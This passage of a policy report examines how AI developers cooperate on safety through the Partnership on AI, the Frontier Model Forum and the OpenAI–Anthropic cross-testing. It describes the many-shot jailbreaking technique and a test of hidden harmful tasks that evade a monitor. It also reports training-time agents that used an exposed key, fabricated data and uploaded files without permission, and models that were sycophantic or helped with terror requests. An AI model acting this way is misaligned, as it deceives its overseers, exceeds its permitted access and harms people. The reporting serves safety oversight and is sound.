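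Congress could also order the slowdown. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. Amodei has moved in the same direction. His November essay proposes legislation with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, among other measures.

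## Whether the Partnership on AI has changed what its members do

The Partnership on AI publishes recommendations, and each member decides whether to follow them. This avoids most problems with competition law, because no member promises to withhold a product. But a member can also attend meetings for years without changing what it does. The Partnership is ten years old, so its record is the longest available test of whether companies, academics and civil society groups can improve AI by working together voluntarily.

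### Who governs the Partnership and who pays for it

Apple joined the five original companies in early 2017 (Roman, 2017, *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*). An older FAQ from the Partnership on AI explains that the founders added six board members from non-profits that year so that companies and everyone else had equal numbers. The line between the two groups was not very sharp. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a director in 2017, and OpenAI counted as a non-profit partner alongside UNICEF and Human Rights Watch.

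At least seven of the 15 outside directors listed in the Partnership's 2023 tax filing worked for technology companies. An equal split stops the companies from outvoting everyone else, but it also prevents the other directors from imposing anything on companies that vote together.

The Partnership had revenue of $9.0 million in 2024 and spent $8.4 million, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. It had run a deficit in each of the previous five years, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $6.6 million at the end of 2023. The Partnership says companies now provide 53% of its revenue and philanthropic donors 47%. With that mix, losing one company would hurt it much less than losing one founder would hurt SAFA, though it could still be crippled if several companies stopped paying.

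eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) reported that the founders promised not to lobby for the time being. The Partnership has since moved closer to policy. It held its first policy forum in 2023 and contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, according to the timeline in its *Progress Through Partnership*. Advising officials differs from lobbying them, but companies with seats on the board have some influence over the advice.

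By July 2026 the Partnership had more than 150 partners in over 20 countries, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). The partner list in its *Annual Report 2025* includes South Korea's AI Safety Institute and several United Nations agencies, so public bodies take part, though none supervises the Partnership. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which both joined in 2017, are no longer on the list, and Anthropic is not on it either.

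### How a recommendation gets written

The Partnership's most relevant work for frontier developers is its guidance on deploying foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The Partnership's staff typically convene a working group of volunteers from companies, universities and charities, draft a text, and revise it after the group comments. They published the draft of this guidance in October 2023, just before the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and asked the public for comments.

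Many of those comments concerned companies that the draft had left out, such as those that modify another developer's model, host it or build it into an app. In November 2024 the Partnership therefore extended the advice to them, according to its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024). The public comments clearly changed the guidance, but that isn't evidence that any company changed what it does because of it.

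Anyone in a working group can argue against a recommendation, but no known published rule gives a company or a charity a veto. In 2016 the founders promised to publish the details of all discussions and meetings. In practice, the Partnership's reports name contributors but generally don't record who objected to what, so outsiders can't tell whether a company weakened a recommendation before publication.

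To use Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance*, a developer chooses a category for its model based on the model's capability and planned release. An online tool then lists recommended practices. Under the guidance, a developer whose model doesn't fit one category should choose the more capable one. The recommendations include publishing regular transparency reports, studying a model's effects on the world with outside researchers, and contributing anonymised data to shared records of AI incidents.

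Companies that join the Partnership endorse a short list of general principles, such as trying to ensure that AI benefits as many people as possible. Joining doesn't oblige a company to follow any particular guidance, and there is no known penalty for ignoring it.

The Partnership's 2023 draft guidance let developers choose which category their models belonged in. It advised developers of the most advanced models to restrict access at first, and to consider open release only once they were confident they could manage the risks. In July 2024 Meta published the trained parameters of Llama 3.1, which it called a frontier-level model. Meta could have argued that Llama 3.1 belonged in a lower category, because the top one was for models that significantly advanced the state of the art and Llama 3.1 roughly matched it. But Meta didn't have to convince anyone of this, and it was still a partner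 at the end of 2025.

### A framework that asks for evidence

The Partnership asked more of companies that supported its framework on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or altered. Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch in February 2023. The framework describes how companies can disclose that AI made something, either directly with a visible label or indirectly with a watermark or data inside the file. Supporters also agreed to publish case studies on how they were applying it.

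Eighteen supporters, including Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, submitted case studies, according to the Partnership. OpenAI's case study describes how the company added information about an image's origin to pictures made with its DALL·E generator. Readers can check that kind of claim by downloading an image and inspecting it.

This is a better design than the deployment guidance, because a supporter that does nothing must either write an embarrassing case study or be conspicuously missing. However, each organisation chose its own example and wrote its own account, so the case studies show work that supporters were proud of and don't measure how often they fell short. Labelling is also cheap compared with delaying a model. European legislators were writing a duty to mark AI-generated content at the same time, so some of these companies would have needed the same tools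 for the EU market anyway.

### What the 2026 Transparency Report found

The broadest evidence on uptake comes from a study the Partnership itself published on 29 April 2026, which examined how well 13 developers document the effects of their models after release. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the developers as Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Seven of the 13 are on the Partnership's 2025 partner list.

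Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They looked for four practices, which they divided into 19 smaller processes such as publishing statistics on how people use a model. They had developed the method for an earlier study, which Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, based on 12 developers and evidence from November 2024. In that study they gave each process one of four ratings:

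- None, if no developer had adopted it.
- Low, if one to three had, or if some had adopted it partially.
- Medium, if four to six had.
- High, if seven or more had.

Of the 17 processes rated, three scored "none", eight "low", four "medium" and two "high". The two that scored high, telling people how to submit feedback and announcing money or staff for research on social impact, are both fairly easy. Systematically reporting AI incidents to a third party according to their severity would have been much more useful for detecting danger, but no developer did it.

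The 2026 study rates progress since then. It separates a few "practice leaders" from the rest of the field, as Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) summarises:

| Practice | Adoption in November 2024 | Leaders' progress, 2025–26 | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use models | Two processes none, two low | Significant | Limited or moderate |
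| Share research on effects on society | Three low, one medium, one high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | One none, one low, two medium | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Two low, one medium, one high | Moderate | Moderate |

The Partnership's summary gives both ratings for the rest of the field on usage information, so that cell is uncertain. The last two columns show progress, not levels of adoption. A field where almost nobody reported incidents at the start can make moderate progress and still report very few.

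The public now has more information about what people use AI for and how it may affect jobs. But nobody outside the companies knows how common serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are. The exception is images of child sexual abuse, which developers report. American law already requires online services to report these images when they find them. This is only one example, but it fits a pattern of companies disclosing harms when they have to.

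In the earlier study, Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only on practices that companies had a business incentive to adopt, such as collecting users' feedback to train better models. Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of published evaluations, similarly suggest that developers often put off disclosures about training data, labour and other such matters unless customers or regulators want them.

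### What public documents can't settle

Under this method, a developer could investigate every incident carefully and get no credit because it published nothing. It could also get credit for a polished account of a process it rarely uses. Pratt and Tanjaya didn't grade the quality of what they found, and note that a low score could mean that a practice is hard or that companies don't want to adopt it. The gap between public and private information is probably growing. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum now share unpublished warnings with each other.

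The sample of developers also changed between the two studies, adding Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek and losing Inflection and the BigCode project. This could explain some of the difference between 2024 and 2026.

It is harder to tell what caused any improvement. The ratings compare leaders with everyone else, not partners with non-partners. In the earlier study, Pratt and Tanjaya held up Anthropic as the example to follow on usage reporting. Anthropic had built Clio, a tool that summarises what people use its models for without exposing individual conversations, and had published the results. Anthropic isn't on the partner list, yet several partners lagged behind it on this practice, which the Partnership recommends.

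Other scorecards don't show much advantage for partners either. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that OpenAI and Meta, both partners, fell from the top two places to the bottom two among six companies that researchers scored every year from 2023 to 2025. The Partnership may still have had an effect, because its members might have disclosed even less without it. But a strong influence on disclosure would probably show up in these comparisons.

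### Would Google DeepMind have done it anyway?

The Partnership's clearest success with a frontier developer concerns data enrichment, in which people label data or rate a model's answers. Companies often hire these workers through contractors, with low pay and little job security. In 2021 the Partnership published recommendations for treating the workers better, and it lists Google DeepMind as having adopted the recommendations in 2022.

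DeepMind and the Partnership both published accounts of what this involved. Researchers planning such a project were to pay workers at least a local living wage, test the task with a small group first, and give workers clear instructions and a way to ask questions. These steps are much more specific than a statement of values, and a worker or contractor could tell whether DeepMind was taking them.

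DeepMind might have done something similar without the Partnership. It already had a committee to review research on human participants, and clear instructions and pilot studies tend to produce better data. One of its managers also sat on the Partnership's board, so the company was partly taking advice it had helped to shape. But a large organisation can leave a sensible idea undone for years because nobody has written it down. The Partnership probably had more effect on when DeepMind acted and what the rules contained than on whether the company cared about the problem.

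Meta cited the Partnership's 2021 advice on publishing research when it released a language model in 2022. The citation is weaker evidence of the Partnership's influence than DeepMind's new procedures, since a company can cite advice that agrees with what it had already decided to do.

The Partnership also says that conversations between members at a 2019 meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains a technical standard for attaching a tamper-evident record of origin to a picture or video. But Adobe was already running one project on the problem that year, and the BBC and Microsoft were soon involved in another. C2PA brought the two projects together. If the meeting helped the participants agree on a single standard, it may have accomplished more than many of the Partnership's reports, but they would have had good reasons to seek each other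 out without it.

### The critics

In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, published *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* in The Intercept. He argued that technology companies had promoted talk of ethics to avoid laws that would restrict them. Governments could leave a technology unregulated, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or severely restrict or even ban it. Ochigame thought companies would support either of the first two options to prevent the third.

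Ochigame's example from the Partnership was its advice on software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. California was considering wider use of such software in bail decisions. Ochigame objected that the Partnership called for minimum standards in its draft when it could have opposed the software outright, which put its advice in the middle option.

The Partnership's published work partly answers this question. In a 2019 report, the Partnership said that existing tools weren't ready to decide on their own whom to keep in jail before trial. In 2020 it argued that the US government should not use a particular tool, PATTERN, to help decide which prisoners to release during the pandemic. So the Partnership is willing to oppose a use of AI outright. But PATTERN belonged to the federal government, and opposing a product sold by one of the Partnership's founders would have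 been harder.

Access Now, a digital rights group that wanted a ban on using facial recognition for mass surveillance, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after a little over a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought that civil society's role inside the Partnership was shrinking.

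This is testimony from one organisation with a strong position on the issue, and a body that includes Amazon and Microsoft was never likely to endorse a ban. But Access Now was well placed to notice whether companies were listening. Events that year also suggest that public pressure did change their conduct. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon barred police from using its software for a year. Microsoft said it didn't sell the technology to American police departments and wouldn't until there was a national law. All three companies were founders of the Partnership, and they acted within days of each other.

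The letter is six years old and predates the synthetic media case studies and the DeepMind example. The Partnership can fairly point to both, and to the many non-profits that have joined or stayed. But its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, seems to accept some of the criticism on the main point. In July 2026 she said that the field of responsible AI has plenty of principles and "what it lacks is proof", according to a Partnership press release.

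Baidu's departure is weaker evidence. It joined in 2018 and didn't renew its membership in 2020. It reportedly cited the cost and its own financial position, though relations between the United States and China were also getting worse. The Partnership lost its only large Chinese technology company. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese developers in the 2026 study, are not on its partner list, which limits how far its members' practices can spread through direct participation.

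### The Progress Hub

The Partnership now plans to collect the proof that Finlay says is missing. In July 2026, alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will list what they are doing, how far they have got and what has resulted. The public should be able to use it from spring 2027. An annual report, *Measures of Progress*, will assess whether these actions are having an effect. A working group from inside and outside the Partnership will guide the report's method.

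The Hub would extend the synthetic media framework's best feature, the requirement that supporters describe something they actually did. It also shares the framework's weakness, because organisations will choose what to submit. The annual report could correct for that if its authors ask for evidence, contact the people affected and name companies that don't reply. Its authors would also have to be free to criticise companies that help fund the Partnership.

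Early contributions to the Hub have come from BBC StoryWorks, a studio that had already made a video series with the Partnership, and from a New America programme on AI for middle powers. Neither trains frontier models. The Hub will be a much better test of the Partnership's influence if OpenAI, Google and Meta submit information they would rather not publish, such as how many serious incidents they had and how long each took to fix.

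### Good practice, danger and restraint

The Partnership has been somewhat useful for spreading good practice among willing companies. It gave DeepMind specific rules for employing data workers, and it persuaded 18 organisations to explain how they disclose AI-generated media. Its guidance is free, so Anthropic or DeepSeek can use it without joining. But these successes involve fairly inexpensive practices, and the 2026 ratings show that most of the field still lags on practices that companies have less reason to adopt.

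The Partnership has done less to detect danger. In 2020 it helped launch the AI Incident Database, which now holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. The database helps researchers see patterns, but it depends largely on incidents that are already public. The Partnership doesn't have a team inside OpenAI or Google with access to unreleased models. It had no known part in uncovering the Medicare or Hugging Face incidents, although OpenAI is a partner.

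The Partnership can't stop a company from releasing a model, and it has never claimed it could. Pratt and Tanjaya wrote that governments should consider requiring disclosure where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest. They also set a timetable for governments to commit money and staff to post-release monitoring of models by September 2025, draw up plans for monitoring incidents by March 2026, and monitor how people use the most capable or risky models by March 2027.

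Finlay (2026) also wants governments to do more, but emphasizes shared science and measurement. Her July essay, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares AI policy today to regulating roads without agreed speed limits or crash tests. Her model is aviation, where governments created an international agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. She asks governments to connect the separate international reports on AI safety, strengthen the network of public institutes that test models, and pay for open research.

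At the Partnership's forum in Geneva, several speakers preferred to apply existing standards, such as consumer protection law and the UN's principles on business and human rights, rather than create new institutions. But according to the Partnership's own account, many companies have never formally committed to the UN principles, and enforcement is inconsistent even among those that have.

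## Sharing safety research while protecting products

The Partnership on AI publishes most of its work, so a company has good reason not to give it anything that would help a rival or an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel for that kind of information. How much companies use such a channel will depend on what they lose by sharing, and they lose much more by sharing some kinds of safety knowledge than others.

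### What a company loses by sharing

A company usually gives up very little by sharing a test method, because few customers choose a chatbot based on the tests its maker ran. Other developers can benefit, since a test that detects deception in one company's model may well detect it in another's. Anthropic has released several of its tests for other developers to use, including SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. The main reason to withhold a test is that developers can train their models to pass it once they have seen it. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies do much of their alignment testing work internally and either don't publish it or publish it late.

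Sharing incident reports is riskier for companies. A company that describes how its model misbehaved helps other developers look for the same behaviour, but it also helps journalists, regulators and anyone who wants to sue. OpenAI has disclosed some incidents anyway, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. During training, one of its agents used an exposed access key to try to retrieve historical data, failed, and made the data up. Another agent uploaded files to the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. These incidents are much less embarrassing than the Medicare incident, but they are useful warnings because any developer that trains agents to look things up could have the same problems.

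Flaws in safeguards are worth sharing because the same attack often works on several companies' models. In April 2024 Anthropic described "many-shot jailbreaking", in which an attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations where an AI answers dangerous questions, then asks a dangerous question of their own. The more invented conversations the prompt contains, the more likely the model is to continue the pattern and answer. Anthropic said it had told researchers at competing companies before it published.

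Describing a flaw before it is fixed shows others how to exploit it, and admitting to a flaw can be bad for business. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes a shutdown by the US government to an alleged jailbreak that worked only in a narrow area of cybersecurity. After Claude Fable 5 became available again in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. It had been developing the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations advanced models for cyberdefence. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's November draft strikingly similar, though nobody has confirmed that one came from the other. A common scale lets companies discuss how serious a flaw is without sharing the prompt that exploits it.

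Sharing a training method hurts a company's business most when the method improves the product as well as its safety. In 2022 OpenAI explained how it had used human ratings to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training also made the model less likely to produce toxic text, so publishing the method helped other developers with both safety and sales. A year later OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training method, citing both competition and safety, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

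Some details have little commercial value but would help an attacker. For example, an attacker could learn what to ask from a list of questions about pathogens that a model should refuse to answer. The Forum has prepared test data of this kind on biological and cyber risks, and it plans to share some tools privately because they are too dangerous to publish. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but a company could also use it to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders couldn't check.

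### How the Forum's system works

The Forum's six member firms signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year in which their experts and lawyers settled its scope. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
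- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A member might describe a group of attackers or the route they used.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the only purposes for which members may use what they learn. A company that hears about a jailbreak can generate artificial examples of it and train its own model to refuse them. It can also use the information to improve its tests, monitoring or incident response plans, but not to make a better product. This rule is sensible but would be hard to enforce. If an engineer learns that a rival's model can find software flaws without human help, she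 can't forget it when she plans her company's next model.

The public knows little about how member firms share reports with each other. Before the agreement, the Forum tested a simple procedure with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum notified researchers working on the same problems at other member firms. It has since built what it describes as legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange, and it aims to connect the teams at each company working on a given risk.

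The Forum hasn't explained whether each report goes to all six members, whether the sender can leave out a particular rival, how quickly a warning must arrive, or whether anyone records if the recipients fixed the flaw. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an advocacy group's assessment of AI companies, also found the details of how the agreement is used unclear. Since sharing is voluntary, a company could apparently sign the agreement and then share very little.

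### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared information in the agreement's categories. Its *Progress Update* lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. With a collection of jailbreaks, a company can test its own model against hundreds of known attacks before release. The Forum also used shared information to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that both a legitimate researcher and an attacker might ask. In May it added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across member firms.

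These reports are some evidence that the system is active, but the Forum didn't say how many warnings members had sent or name any flaw that a company fixed because a rival warned it. The Forum has to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but it could publish the number of reports from each member and the typical time to a repair, neither of which would help an attacker much. Without such figures, outsiders have to take the word of the Forum, which its members fund, that it is succeeding.

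Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described two channels for sharing information in his testimony to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum publishes general information about capabilities, risks and good practice on its website, and members privately exchange information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. He gave Congress no examples of what members had shared privately.

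Most of Meserole's testimony was about the cyber abilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which he argued should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos. Meserole said policymakers had known too little about this trend and that their surprise should be a warning.

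This reflects rather badly on the Forum's arrangements. More than a year earlier, its members had agreed to tell each other about dangerous cyber capabilities, but the exchange did not include government. The forecast Meserole cited was public, though, and several members had separate voluntary channels to CAISI, the government's testers, so officials could have been better prepared without access to the Forum's secrets. Still, warning five competitors and no public authority does little to prepare anyone else for a new danger.

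Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Export controls can apply to technical information as well as goods. He also wanted to know when sensitive information that companies voluntarily give an agency might become public. He preferred strengthening existing channels to setting up new institutions, because companies share more with people they already trust.

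### The Forum's mandate and its membership

In July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it the task of establishing "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". The Forum elsewhere names civil society as one of the intended participants. In May 2026, it described a narrower arrangement, a private channel between six companies.

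The Forum presents this as a first step. In February 2026 it planned to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. It gave no date for either and has announced no plan to include universities or charities in the private channel.

One reasonable argument for starting small, made by the Frontier Model Forum, is that companies share less if they think it could expose them to a fine, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. The Forum therefore separates voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a public authority about a specific event. It told a government workshop in May that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. If telling the Forum about a near miss meant having to tell a regulator, some members would probably stop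 mentioning them.

However, this arrangement leaves out many of the people a flaw might hurt. Under the agreement as described, a developer could warn its five rivals about a dangerous weakness and say nothing to a hospital that uses the model. Civil society groups get only what the Forum publishes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page includes 2026 briefs on the security of AI agents, on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and on agents that use biological tools. This general advice can help a company improve its practices, but outsiders can't use it to find out whether a particular model has a particular flaw.

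Companies outside the Forum have started to organise separately. In July 2026, after the break-in by OpenAI's agents, more than 30 firms joined the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, notes that these three developers of closed models did not take part. If the Forum and the Alliance don't share information, a warning about a flaw that affects both open and closed models might reach only some of the companies that need it.

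### Cooperation against distillation

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel is against companies that copy its members' models. Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which gives the student some of the teacher's abilities at much lower cost. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They call it adversarial distillation when someone else distills their models on a large scale without permission.

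On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times copy of the story, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

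Sharing helps because a company that copies models can spread its requests over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the same people also use OpenAI's and Google's models, each company sees only part of the pattern. One company could tell the others how to recognize suspicious accounts or prompts, and the others could search their own records for them. Cybersecurity firms already share information about attackers this way.

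Meserole gave Congress a safety argument for this work. Distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, so a hostile government could use the copy for cyberattacks. If the copier then publishes it, criminals can use it too. This argument is plausible, but the companies also have a lot of money at stake. According to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's story, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year.

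This case suggests that companies share more readily when the information protects their products. Three close competitors cooperated against a threat to their sales, and one of them publicly confirmed it. There is no comparable confirmation that any of them uses the Forum to tell the others about its own models' worst incidents.

One case can't settle the question, though. OpenAI was pressing Congress to act on distillation at the time, so it had an unusual reason to talk about the cooperation, and other exchanges may have stayed secret. Information about distillation is also easy to share because it concerns an outsider's misconduct and reveals little about a company's own models. Members had also signed an agreement covering jailbreaks and biological weapons a year before Bloomberg's report. Most likely, companies will share for safety's sake when doing so does little harm to their business,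 and will share faster when it also saves them money.

Fear of copying also affects dealings between American companies. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought it, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. In early December the two companies reached a new agreement, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. A contract was enough to restore commercial access even though the companies' leaders had been fighting in court. A similar contract might work for safety tests, which also require one company to let a rival collect its model's answers.

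### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, all of which were already on sale. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies published the results together on 27 August.

Each company tested the other's models through its API, the connection that outside software uses to send requests to a model. Both relaxed some of the filters outside the model that would have blocked the tests. They wanted to see how the models themselves behaved when given the chance to do harm, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see this behaviour.

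In Anthropic's most labour-intensive test, a version of Claude without the usual refusals played a user and invented difficult situations. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, and researchers also reviewed the results. The scores for misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns.

Anthropic found no severely misaligned models from either company, but all the models it tested behaved worryingly in some simulations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with obviously harmful requests, such as shopping for nuclear materials or planning a terrorist attack, when the instructions at the start of the conversation encouraged cooperation. Usually a direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things, but it helped less fully and took more persuading. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement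 with the user, and in extreme cases models encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, although some of the apparent failures in one test were mistakes by the automatic grader. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused less often and made more things up. In one test of keeping a password secret, Opus 4 correctly identified the user's request as a trick and planned to reveal nothing, but then revealed the password.

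Both companies published results that favoured their competitor, which makes the exercise more credible than an advertisement. But there were several limits:

- Neither company was equally familiar with both sets of models, and both warned against precise comparisons.
- Anthropic couldn't run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its testing software didn't work with it.
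- Claude acted as both examiner and judge in many of Anthropic's tests. Some of OpenAI's test conversations were ones that people had written to find weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which may have made them easier for Claude.
- OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so the public learned about the faults of older models.

It is also hard to tell how much the exercise changed. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly confirmed its existing research priorities, and that GPT-5 had already improved on several of the problems. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models and improved its tests. Neither company named a fault it had fixed because of the other's report. Since every model was already public, the exercise couldn't show what a company would do if a rival found a danger just before a profitable release.

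Competition also nearly disrupted the collaboration. On 29 July 2025, after the tests but before the companies published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. It promised to keep access open for safety tests. This suggests that companies can separate testing from ordinary commercial use, at least while both want to.

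### The talks about a further agreement

Reports in September 2026 that the two companies were about to test each other's models again warrant some caution, because no agreement had been confirmed by early December. The original story, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, says only that they had come close to a deal. According to the summary in Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers held the talks earlier in the year. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that it was unclear whether they had finalised anything before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Several other outlets described the talks as ongoing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, notes that nobody had presented the pact as complete.

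Under the reported terms, the companies would protect their products by giving each other API access to their commercial models but not their unreleased ones, and by not keeping each other's data. The ban on keeping data makes it harder for a tester to use a rival's answers for distillation. But it could also make the tests less useful, because researchers often go back to old transcripts when somebody disputes a result or discovers a new kind of failure. The companies could solve this by leaving the transcripts with an outside auditor.

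A binding contract would still improve on the 2025 exercise, because neither company could quietly withdraw halfway through. Excluding unreleased models is a more serious weakness. A company could use a rival's findings to improve its next model, but the rival could not object to that model until customers were using it.

### Are companies becoming more or less open?

A few years ago many people worried that AI researchers were publishing too much. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading text. The Partnership on AI ran discussions about such cases and in 2021 published recommendations for responsible publication. It advised researchers to write about the possible harms of their work, research leaders to review risks early in a project, and conferences to consider risks when judging papers. But it didn't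 want researchers to keep everything secret.

Companies have since become more secretive, mostly for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which OpenAI and Meta fell sharply between 2023 and 2025, measures openness more systematically. It scores developers on 100 one-point indicators of what they disclose about how they built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

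The researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group of companies. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe. Still, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the Index all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to lead. Membership of the Forum hasn't made them unusually open with the public, though it may have made them more open with each other.

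Companies still publish a lot of safety research, but they concentrate on certain subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly wrote about alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model. It also found few papers on areas such as medical uses, finance and persuasion. This doesn't prove that companies are hiding what they know. But if they don't study these problems, or don't publish what they find, hardly anyone else can study them, because the companies have the records of how people use their models.

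Developers have become more open about how they intend their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers from several countries now publish "model specs", documents that describe this intended behavior. Outsiders can judge a model against its spec. Publishing a spec also carries fairly little commercial risk, because it doesn't reveal how often the model fails.

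### Ways to share without giving everything away

One solution is a trusted intermediary that collects reports from companies, removes details that would reveal a product or plan, and passes on the rest. The Forum already does some of this for its members. An intermediary that companies didn't fund would be more independent, and it could compare reports that no company would show to a rival. According to The Standard, signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire auditors. These auditors could act as intermediaries, but each company will hire its own, and no reported term of the accord requires an auditor to warn other companies about what it finds.

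Companies could set up an intermediary by contract, without government help. They would need that help if they wanted the intermediary to receive secret intelligence or to compel an unwilling company to share information. Government testing bodies can also make cooperation easier. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exercise that common testing tools would simplify future rounds, and it named CAISI and AISI among the organisations that could help.

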